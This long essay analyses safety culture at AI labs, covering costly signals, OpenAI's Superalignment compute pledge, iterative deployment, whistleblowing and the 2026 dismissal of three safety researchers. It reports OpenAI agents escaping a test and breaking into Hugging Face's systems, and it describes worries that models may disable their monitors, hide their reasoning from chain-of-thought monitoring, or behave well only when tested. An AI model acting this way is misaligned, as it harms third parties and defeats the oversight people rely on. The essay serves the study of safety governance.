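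Suppose an employee thinks it equally likely that the chief executive does or doesn't put safety first. If 95% of leaders who put safety first praise it in speeches, and 90% of other leaders do too, a speech raises the employee's estimate from 50% to only 51%. If 60% of leaders who put safety first would delay a risky release, and only 10% of the others would, a delay raises the estimate from 50% to 86%, while going ahead with the release lowers it from 50% to 31%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one decision can outweigh years of speeches. A delay is less informative if it brings good publicity or if a regulator was about to demand it, because a leader who doesn't put safety first would also have reason to delay.

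### Talks and memos

Dario Amodei, who talks to Anthropic's whole staff every two weeks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends between a third and 40% of his time making sure the company's culture is good. A chief executive's time is scarce and he could spend it on sales, so this shows that he cares what his staff believe. We can't tell from it whether those beliefs would help anyone stop a release he wanted.

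OpenAI's leaders have also spoken strongly about safety. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, argued that society will need powerful AI for defence, but that this "must not" become an excuse for recklessness, and he called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). A week later Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Both men spoke after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and almost any executive would have said something similar at that point.

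Staff can compare these statements with what OpenAI did when Altman considered a commercial threat urgent. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising and other products, encouraged people to change teams temporarily and set up a daily call for those responsible. OpenAI's pauses in training after the Hugging Face attack suggest that a safety failure can also change its plans, at least after outsiders learn of it.

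A leader's example can undercut what he tells others. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for a book and an article in The Atlantic. Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board dismissed him in 2023, according to the article as quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Some of the people who described his conduct had fallen out with him, and the word "seemingly" allows for an innocent explanation. But if executives under him believed he was doing this, they had reason to think the processes were negotiable.

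Google DeepMind staff have heard different messages from different leaders. Hassabis, who runs the lab, told Time in January 2023 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". In February 2025 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned to work on its Gemini models, wrote to the staff building them that the final race to artificial general intelligence was under way. He recommended a 60-hour week and complained that the company kept building "nanny products" full of filters. Brin is also one of the two shareholders who control the lab's parent company. If an employee wanted more time for a safety test and a manager wanted to launch, each could quote a leader in support.

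Elon Musk's company xAI is the clearest contrast. In February 2026, The Verge reported accounts from two anonymous former employees. One called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and the other said Musk was trying to make the company's model, Grok, less restrained because he associated safety with censorship. If they were right, staff at xAI would learn to treat safeguards as defects. Seven months later, Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's proposal to slow down frontier AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He gave up nothing by agreeing, so his staff had little reason to change how they worked.

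### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise looked like an ideal costly signal, because computing power is the resource AI researchers compete for most, and anyone inside the company with the right figures could have checked whether the team received it.

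The promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it near the end, so executives could refuse any particular request without openly breaking the promise.

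Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint the day he made it. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

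These accounts come from people who wanted more resources, and most researchers at an AI lab would probably say they need more computing power. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team received, but it didn't. It technically had three more years to deliver the full amount, but once it dissolved the team, nobody had a claim to the rest.

This is partly a failure of leadership, since the executives who made the promise also controlled the allocation. It is also a failure of structure, because no director or outside auditor publicly had the job of checking the figure, and the team had no budget that executives couldn't reduce. Hopkins would have recommended a protected budget for the same reason he recommended one for BP's safety engineers. A written allocation controlled by someone outside the product organisation would have tested whether OpenAI's leaders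 meant their promise.

Other safety staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about its risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish. He couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, and his count depends on whom he considered a safety researcher.

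### Counting the safety staff

The labs don't publish how many people work on safety. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell a Bloomberg columnist, she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, make an estimate. According to her 2026 column, which Mint carried, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety among the four labs' more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

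Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373. That is about 5% of its staff if it had about 2,500 employees at the time, the number Amodei gave Patel in February 2026. The share at the other three combined was about 3%. The difference fits Anthropic's reputation for safety, though people at a company with that reputation may also be more likely to mention safety in their online profiles.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary research fellows and people who look for security bugs in exchange for rewards. It also counted work on harms such as chatbots that worsen users' psychosis, so the number working on catastrophic risks may be much smaller. But it would have missed staff who reveal little about their jobs online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but again declined to provide their own. xAI did not reply.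 Even if the true number were three times as high, about nine in ten employees would be working on something else.

Nobody knows what the right proportion is. The columnist notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did much of DeepMind's prize-winning work on protein structure. He or she uses this to show that companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian efforts, but it also suggests that a few people can do a great deal when their leaders support them. NASA's safety department had plenty of staff but little influence over shuttle launches. A count of safety staff would be more informative if it came with the number of releases those staff had delayed.

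Anthropic objected that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This could mean that engineers throughout the company feel responsible for safety, or that safety specialists report to managers with launch dates to meet, the arrangement Hopkins blamed at BP. Anthropic could clarify which by explaining who sets these employees' pay and whom they can approach when their manager disagrees.

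OpenAI has repeatedly moved safety work out of dedicated teams. In February 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. That summer it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed severe risks. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* dates this to July, while Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* dates it to August and reports that, according to OpenAI, other teams took over the work.

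Brockman, OpenAI's president, later admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. The Preparedness team may have made that mistake before it was disbanded, so the reorganisation may not be the cause. But a company that wanted to show it took such an error seriously would normally strengthen the group that assesses the risk. Spreading the work among other teams makes it harder for staff or a board committee to tell who is responsible for the next assessment.

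### Equity, promotion and deadlines

Shares give employees a direct interest in a lab's commercial success. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Someone who expects to sell shares next year loses money if a safety problem delays a major product, whatever their manager thinks of safety. This incentive is strongest when employees hold much of their wealth in the company and can sell only at certain times.

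Anthropic's founders have tried to weaken this link for themselves. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with a stake worth $20 billion would keep about $4 billion. If a long delay reduced the share price by a tenth, the founder would personally lose $400 million instead of $2 billion, and the other $1.6 billion would come out of future donations.

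The pledge is expensive to keep, which makes it credible evidence, but mainly of generosity. A leader who is indifferent to money has one less reason to rush, but ambition and rivalry remain. He may still want his company to win because he enjoys leading it or trusts himself with powerful AI more than he trusts his competitors. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, yet Leike resigned a year later because he thought its leaders had the wrong priorities.

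Promotion is harder to study, because labs rarely explain why someone got a job. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year, wrote in a mostly admiring 2025 account, quoted by Jarvis, that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. He thought skill at office politics mattered less there than elsewhere. This is a sensible way to run a research company, but it tends to favour people who build things. Someone who prevents a bad release can point only to a late product, and colleagues can always argue that the earlier release would have been safe.

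French-Owen also said that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built and released it in seven weeks, often working past 11 at night (Particle.news, *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*). The company expected staff to start projects without waiting for permission, and its workforce tripled to about 3,000 in a year. French-Owen didn't claim that the Codex team skipped safety tests, and he thought outsiders underestimated how much safety work OpenAI did. He added that this work dealt more with practical misuse than with an AI system seeking power. But on a schedule like that, an engineer who found something odd on the last day would have needed a lot of confidence to ask colleagues to delay the release.

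A company's source of income can also affect what its leaders reward. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expected the company to break its promises about advertising eventually, because it was building a business that would reward it for doing so. Her argument was about incentives and didn't assume that anyone at OpenAI had acted in bad faith.

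### Why OpenAI learns by releasing

OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment combines several of these signals. Staff learn from it that when they are unsure about a model, they should release it carefully and watch. In Kreps's terms, it is the simple principle that people apply when no rule covers the case.

Gradual release began as a form of caution. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, a program that generated text, so it first released a small version and then three larger ones over nine months. In a 2025 post that thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI explained the practice in terms of how it expects AI to develop. If artificial general intelligence arrived in a sudden leap, a lab could only rehearse for that moment and would have to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated care. If progress is continuous, each system resembles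 the one before, and learning from the current one is the best way to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives governments and the public time to adapt.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to this history. The post presented the handling of GPT-2 as an example of the old, overcautious thinking, but Brundage regarded the staged release as iterative deployment done properly. He was more worried about the burden of proof and argued, according to Fortune (2025), that the post subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed they were an immediate danger. NASA's managers had likewise demanded proof of danger from the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing.

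The case for iterative deployment depends on whether a company learns faster than the stakes rise. If each new generation of models doubles the harm a typical failure does, and lessons from the last generation make failures 30% rarer, expected harm still grows by 40% per generation (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). To keep it from growing, the company would have to at least halve the number of failures each time. This arithmetic also assumes that people can recover from every failure and learn from it, so a single irreversible failure would make the average irrelevant.

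### Robinson's essay and the replies

David Robinson made a similar argument without the numbers in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026). He wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the scale of these failures was growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an NPR interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said trial and error had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more rigour than was needed even a few months earlier.

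Robinson blamed a shared attitude of confidence more than any individual. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes an approach to safety that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and argues that humility doesn't come naturally to people who succeeded through extreme confidence. This optimism is an assumption in Schein's sense, because past success has taught people to stop questioning it.

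Robinson's alternative was redundancy, like that in nuclear plants and airports. On NPR he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who sleeps badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards catch the error, so passengers' safety doesn't depend on one person. If a mechanic and an inspector each miss one fault in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. Robinson thought labs had far less of this protection, and he attributed this partly to his lack of colleagues from aviation or nuclear power.

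Redundancy works much less well when one cause can defeat several safeguards. A tired mechanic doesn't make the inspector tired, but an AI agent skilled enough to escape its container may also be able to switch off the program that monitors it. Robinson recognised this difficulty, telling NPR that a model may become better at escaping than people are at containing it, and that its makers would then have to rely on it wanting to do the right thing. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes his worry that models may also recognise a safety test and behave well only during it. He considered alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions, a scientific question that nobody yet knew how to answer. He therefore wanted new science before anyone built significantly more capable systems. This is a much larger demand than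 hiring safety engineers, because nobody can plan when a scientific discovery will happen.

Gulf News reports that OpenAI not only said it pauses when it needs to, but also that it was strengthening security in its testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. These protections are useful, but OpenAI announced them after its agents had escaped, which fits Robinson's description of a company that improves its safeguards in response to failures. OpenAI's reply didn't address his claim about missing expertise.

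The people who answered Robinson most fully mostly agreed with him. Joshua Achiam, who had resigned from OpenAI a few months earlier, vouched for him as sober and thoughtful, and said Robinson had not joined the company with fixed opinions about existential risk. Without that detail, a reader might suspect that Robinson had opposed the technology from the start. In the exchange thezvi quoted, Brundage went further and said he regretted helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment". He wrote that it might have made sense briefly in the days of GPT-3, a 2020 model, but had since given people a "license to sloppiness".

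An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as a massive success. He argued that if building much more powerful systems this way has now become too dangerous, the company learned that through iterative deployment. Brundage agreed that a lab should learn from use whatever it can't learn otherwise. He objected only to releasing a product with known flaws, which speeds up releases without speeding up learning. A lab could apply his distinction by listing, before each release, what it hopes to learn and which known flaws remain; a release with many known flaws and little to learn is mainly commercial.

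The Hugging Face attack complicates roon's defence, because the agents responsible were in a test, not a released product. Iterative deployment assumes that a company controls how much of the world its model can reach and widens that reach in steps. An agent that breaks out during testing skips those steps. OpenAI did learn from the attack, but it harmed another company that had never agreed to take part.

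Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks Robinson's remedy would not go far enough for systems smarter than people. He calls Robinson's concerns mundane, though Robinson told NPR that he worries most about losing control of such a system. Tom's Hardware points out that the industries Robinson admires learned largely from disasters. Their safety record is therefore partly a product of the trial and error he wants AI labs to abandon. Robinson answers that AI companies can borrow those lessons without repeating the accidents. He also wrote that he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought to change its thinking, but that the pace of work there made this almost impossible.

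## Speaking up, resigning and being dismissed

An employee who shares Robinson's worries can raise them inside the company, take them to someone outside, or resign as he did. Directors depend heavily on people who speak up inside, because they rarely see test results themselves. If a worrying result has to go through four people to reach the board, and each passes it on without softening it 80% of the time, the board will hear the unsoftened result only 41% of the time. If each person does so 95% of the time, the figure rises to 81%.

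People can also report a problem clearly without getting it fixed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democratic members of the US House wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 about its treatment of safety staff. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, a better channel to those executives would not have helped, but a channel to the directors might have.

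### Why a good team may report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. A colleague who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In some units nurses discussed mistakes openly, while in others they kept quiet for fear of blame. His ranking of the units from most to least open closely matched their ranking from most to fewest recorded errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson concluded that the better-led units probably didn't make more errors but were more willing to admit them.

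Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. But the result shows how a count of reports can mislead. If one team reports 16 of its 20 errors and another reports 10 of its 40, the second may look safer even though it made twice as many errors. A lab's directors could misread incident reports in the same way. A rise in reports after a new manager arrives may be a good sign that staff have become more willing to report problems.

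Edmondson later studied psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish a member for raising a problem or admitting an error. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more of it were more likely to ask for help and discuss their mistakes, and performed better. Success may have made some teams feel safe, so the study doesn't show which came first.

Psychological safety usually describes how members of a team treat each other. An AI researcher may feel free to tell colleagues that a model is dangerous but fear how the legal department will respond if she tells an outside auditor. Open debate inside a lab therefore does not guarantee that bad news reaches outsiders who could check it.

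### What pilots can report without punishment

Aviation has a reporting system that doesn't depend on employees trusting their managers. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

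The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can use this Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to report any event or condition they think endangered safety. NASA's analysts may telephone the person for details. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and send warnings to the FAA and the industry.

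Someone who broke a rule also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if these conditions hold:

- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

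The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence in an enforcement case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes it on to the authorities. The system doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own employee, and it can't make anyone act on a warning. NASA had been running the system for nearly ten years when its own managers challenged the Morton Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch, and Thiokol's managers then overrode the engineers.

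Safety specialists call the principle behind such arrangements a just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it in 1997 as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to share safety information but also know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In one common version, managers support a person who makes an honest slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it, and discipline someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger. Sidney Dekker, another specialist in accidents, objects that the line is never this clear and that it matters more who draws it. A manager who judges an act after the event, with his own reputation at stake, may consider it reckless even if a colleague would consider it a slip.

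An AI lab would find the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the sender fairly well because thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but perhaps only a dozen people know about a problem in one training run. Their reports would also contain trade secrets, which pilots' reports rarely do. The labs would have to agree on which outside body would receive the reports and what it could share with their competitors.

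### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

For years, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

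Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises. That summer, Anthropic admitted it had put similar terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

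OpenAI's board could have learned about these agreements before Vox did, but the former staff a director might have asked had promised to keep quiet. The terms also distorted what the public knew, so until May 2024, silence from former staff was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms and to set up an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks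 that worried them weren't illegal.

### The resignations and the petition of 2026

By 2026 people leaving the labs could speak more freely, but Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter to Anthropic that February named no decision that outsiders could check. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI the same month is easier to assess, because anyone could see the advertising she objected to and can check whether the company keeps its promises about it.

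Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The published investigation of the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, though his estimate of the danger could still be wrong.

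More unusually, several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). They had more to lose than Coxon did because they still worked for the company they were criticising. Anthropic apparently tolerated this, which reflects well on its culture, although the content of the criticism does not.

Employees had also organised across companies. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed it, put the number of signatories at 1,386. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. Some of those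 who did not sign will have disagreed with the letter, while others may never have seen it or may have worried about their careers.

In September, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the general idea of pacing. Neither promised to slow down by any particular amount, and their firmest commitment was to let outside evaluators into their companies. The employees probably had some influence, but the Hugging Face attack and the political reaction to it also pushed the chief executives in the same direction.

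Curi gives a clearer example of staff influence. Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Researchers also say they helped persuade the company to support state regulation, although an OpenAI spokesperson said its positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Elite researchers are scarce, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so executives listen to them. That scarcity doesn't protect a junior tester who finds a flaw the night before a release.

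### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, on monitoring a model's chain of thought. Many recent models write out this reasoning as they work on a problem, and reading it gives people a chance to catch a model that is planning something harmful. The three feared that new designs would let models reason without writing as much down.

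Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt, and then shared a version with him that left out company secrets.

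Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR wasn't getting enough access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

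On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later managers called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

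The researchers say they got different explanations, none of them in writing. Korbak says his was about how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

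Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting work, and says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. By her account in Financial Express, she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive at once and again asked IT to end her access. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself, but didn't publicly explain what it objected to.

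On 8 October the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied being the source of the leak and said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts. They also wanted clear rules on how staff could work with outside organisations.

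OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for challenging ideas, and agreed with the letter about monitoring. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

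### What outsiders can't establish

OpenAI had reason to be concerned about secrecy. A leaked design could help a less careful competitor, and Anthropic also didn't let its staff share model architectures with METR. When an employee discusses sensitive work with an outsider in disappearing messages, the employer can't check what he said and may reasonably decide that it can't trust him, even without proof of a leak.

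Because the messages were deleted, the researchers also lack evidence that might clear them. Korbak answers that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The two accounts could both be true. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The company publicly accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, which someone can do without passing it to an outsider. If both accounts are true, the dispute would be about whether the violations deserved dismissal. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of Balesni hoped the episode was just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people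 after a difficult summer.

The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If dozens of people used Signal for work and only the three critics lost their jobs, retaliation would be the likelier explanation. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if it had also dismissed people with no record of criticism for similar violations. Only OpenAI has the records that could answer this. The House Democrats asked it to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

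Earlier cases make some observers suspicious but don't settle this one. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. An employer can nearly always find a rule an active employee has broken, and some active critics really do break rules.

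### Why the dismissals may silence people even if they were fair

Staff who remained at OpenAI had to decide what was safe for them to do, and they could do so without knowing whether the dismissals were justified. To use invented figures, suppose an employee thinks there is a 25% chance that the three lost their jobs for their views. If they did, she puts her own risk of dismissal for talking frankly to an auditor at 10%. If they didn't, she puts it at 0.5%, the same as before. Her overall risk is now about 2.9% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 0.5%), nearly six times what it was, although she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth. With $2 million in equity at stake, her expected loss from speaking has risen from $10,000 to about $57,500. Because the benefit of her warning would go mostly to other people, even a small increase in risk could keep her quiet.

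The risk is even higher if she can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals. If she knows that Signal is forbidden, she can use another channel, but if she knows only that three people lost the company's trust, she may avoid outside experts altogether. A just culture therefore needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct as well as leniency. OpenAI could publish precise rules on contact with auditors without revealing anything about the three researchers, and these rules would reduce the fear even if the company had treated them unfairly.

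OpenAI's leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which is close to the language of just culture. Wang's account of the email is hard to reconcile with that promise, because she says she reported her own mistake at once, and a just culture is meant to protect people who do that. But if OpenAI has evidence of something worse, as it implies, there is no contradiction.

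Most of the evidence that staff are afraid comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in this being true, and people who sympathise with him are the most likely to have contacted him. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in thezvi that OpenAI employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. The company's researchers usually argue in public, so their silence is some evidence of fear, though lawyers may have asked them not to comment.

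OpenAI's culture had recently looked much freer. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If a lab lets its critics speak for a year and then dismisses three of them in one afternoon, staff will probably give more weight to the dismissals than to the year of openness.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information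 or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who wants to warn the public through Apollo would therefore need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence.

### Reporting channels and the law

Several labs have set up internal channels for raising concerns since the "Right to Warn" letter. OpenAI has a published policy and a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and Anthropic lets staff anonymously report breaches of its frontier safety framework. These channels are an improvement on WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal, in which employees had no confidential way to give information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But with these channels, the company still receives the reports, decides what they mean and pays the people who handle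 them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to have an internal channel through which employees who work on serious risks can report anonymously. Developers must update the person who reported every month and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting a sufficiently grave danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to deal with it. The quarterly summary is valuable because it gives directors a source of bad news that executives can't simply block.

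SB 53 leaves a good deal uncovered:

- It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something by accident may not qualify, nor does a contractor.
- A danger has to be catastrophic to count, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.
- It doesn't cover conversations with journalists or with private bodies such as METR and Redwood.

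Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs the law covers. Their warnings to managers might qualify if they had reason to think the danger was that serious, but their conversations with Greenblatt would not. They would also have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, which is difficult when the employer cites a breach of confidentiality.

Federal law offers AI employees no specific protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal and well below SB 53's threshold. Companies could not force such disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblowers, call the bill the most robust proposal so far but still find gaps in it. It mainly protects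 people who report to their managers or the government. It offers no financial reward to make up for a lost career, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains.

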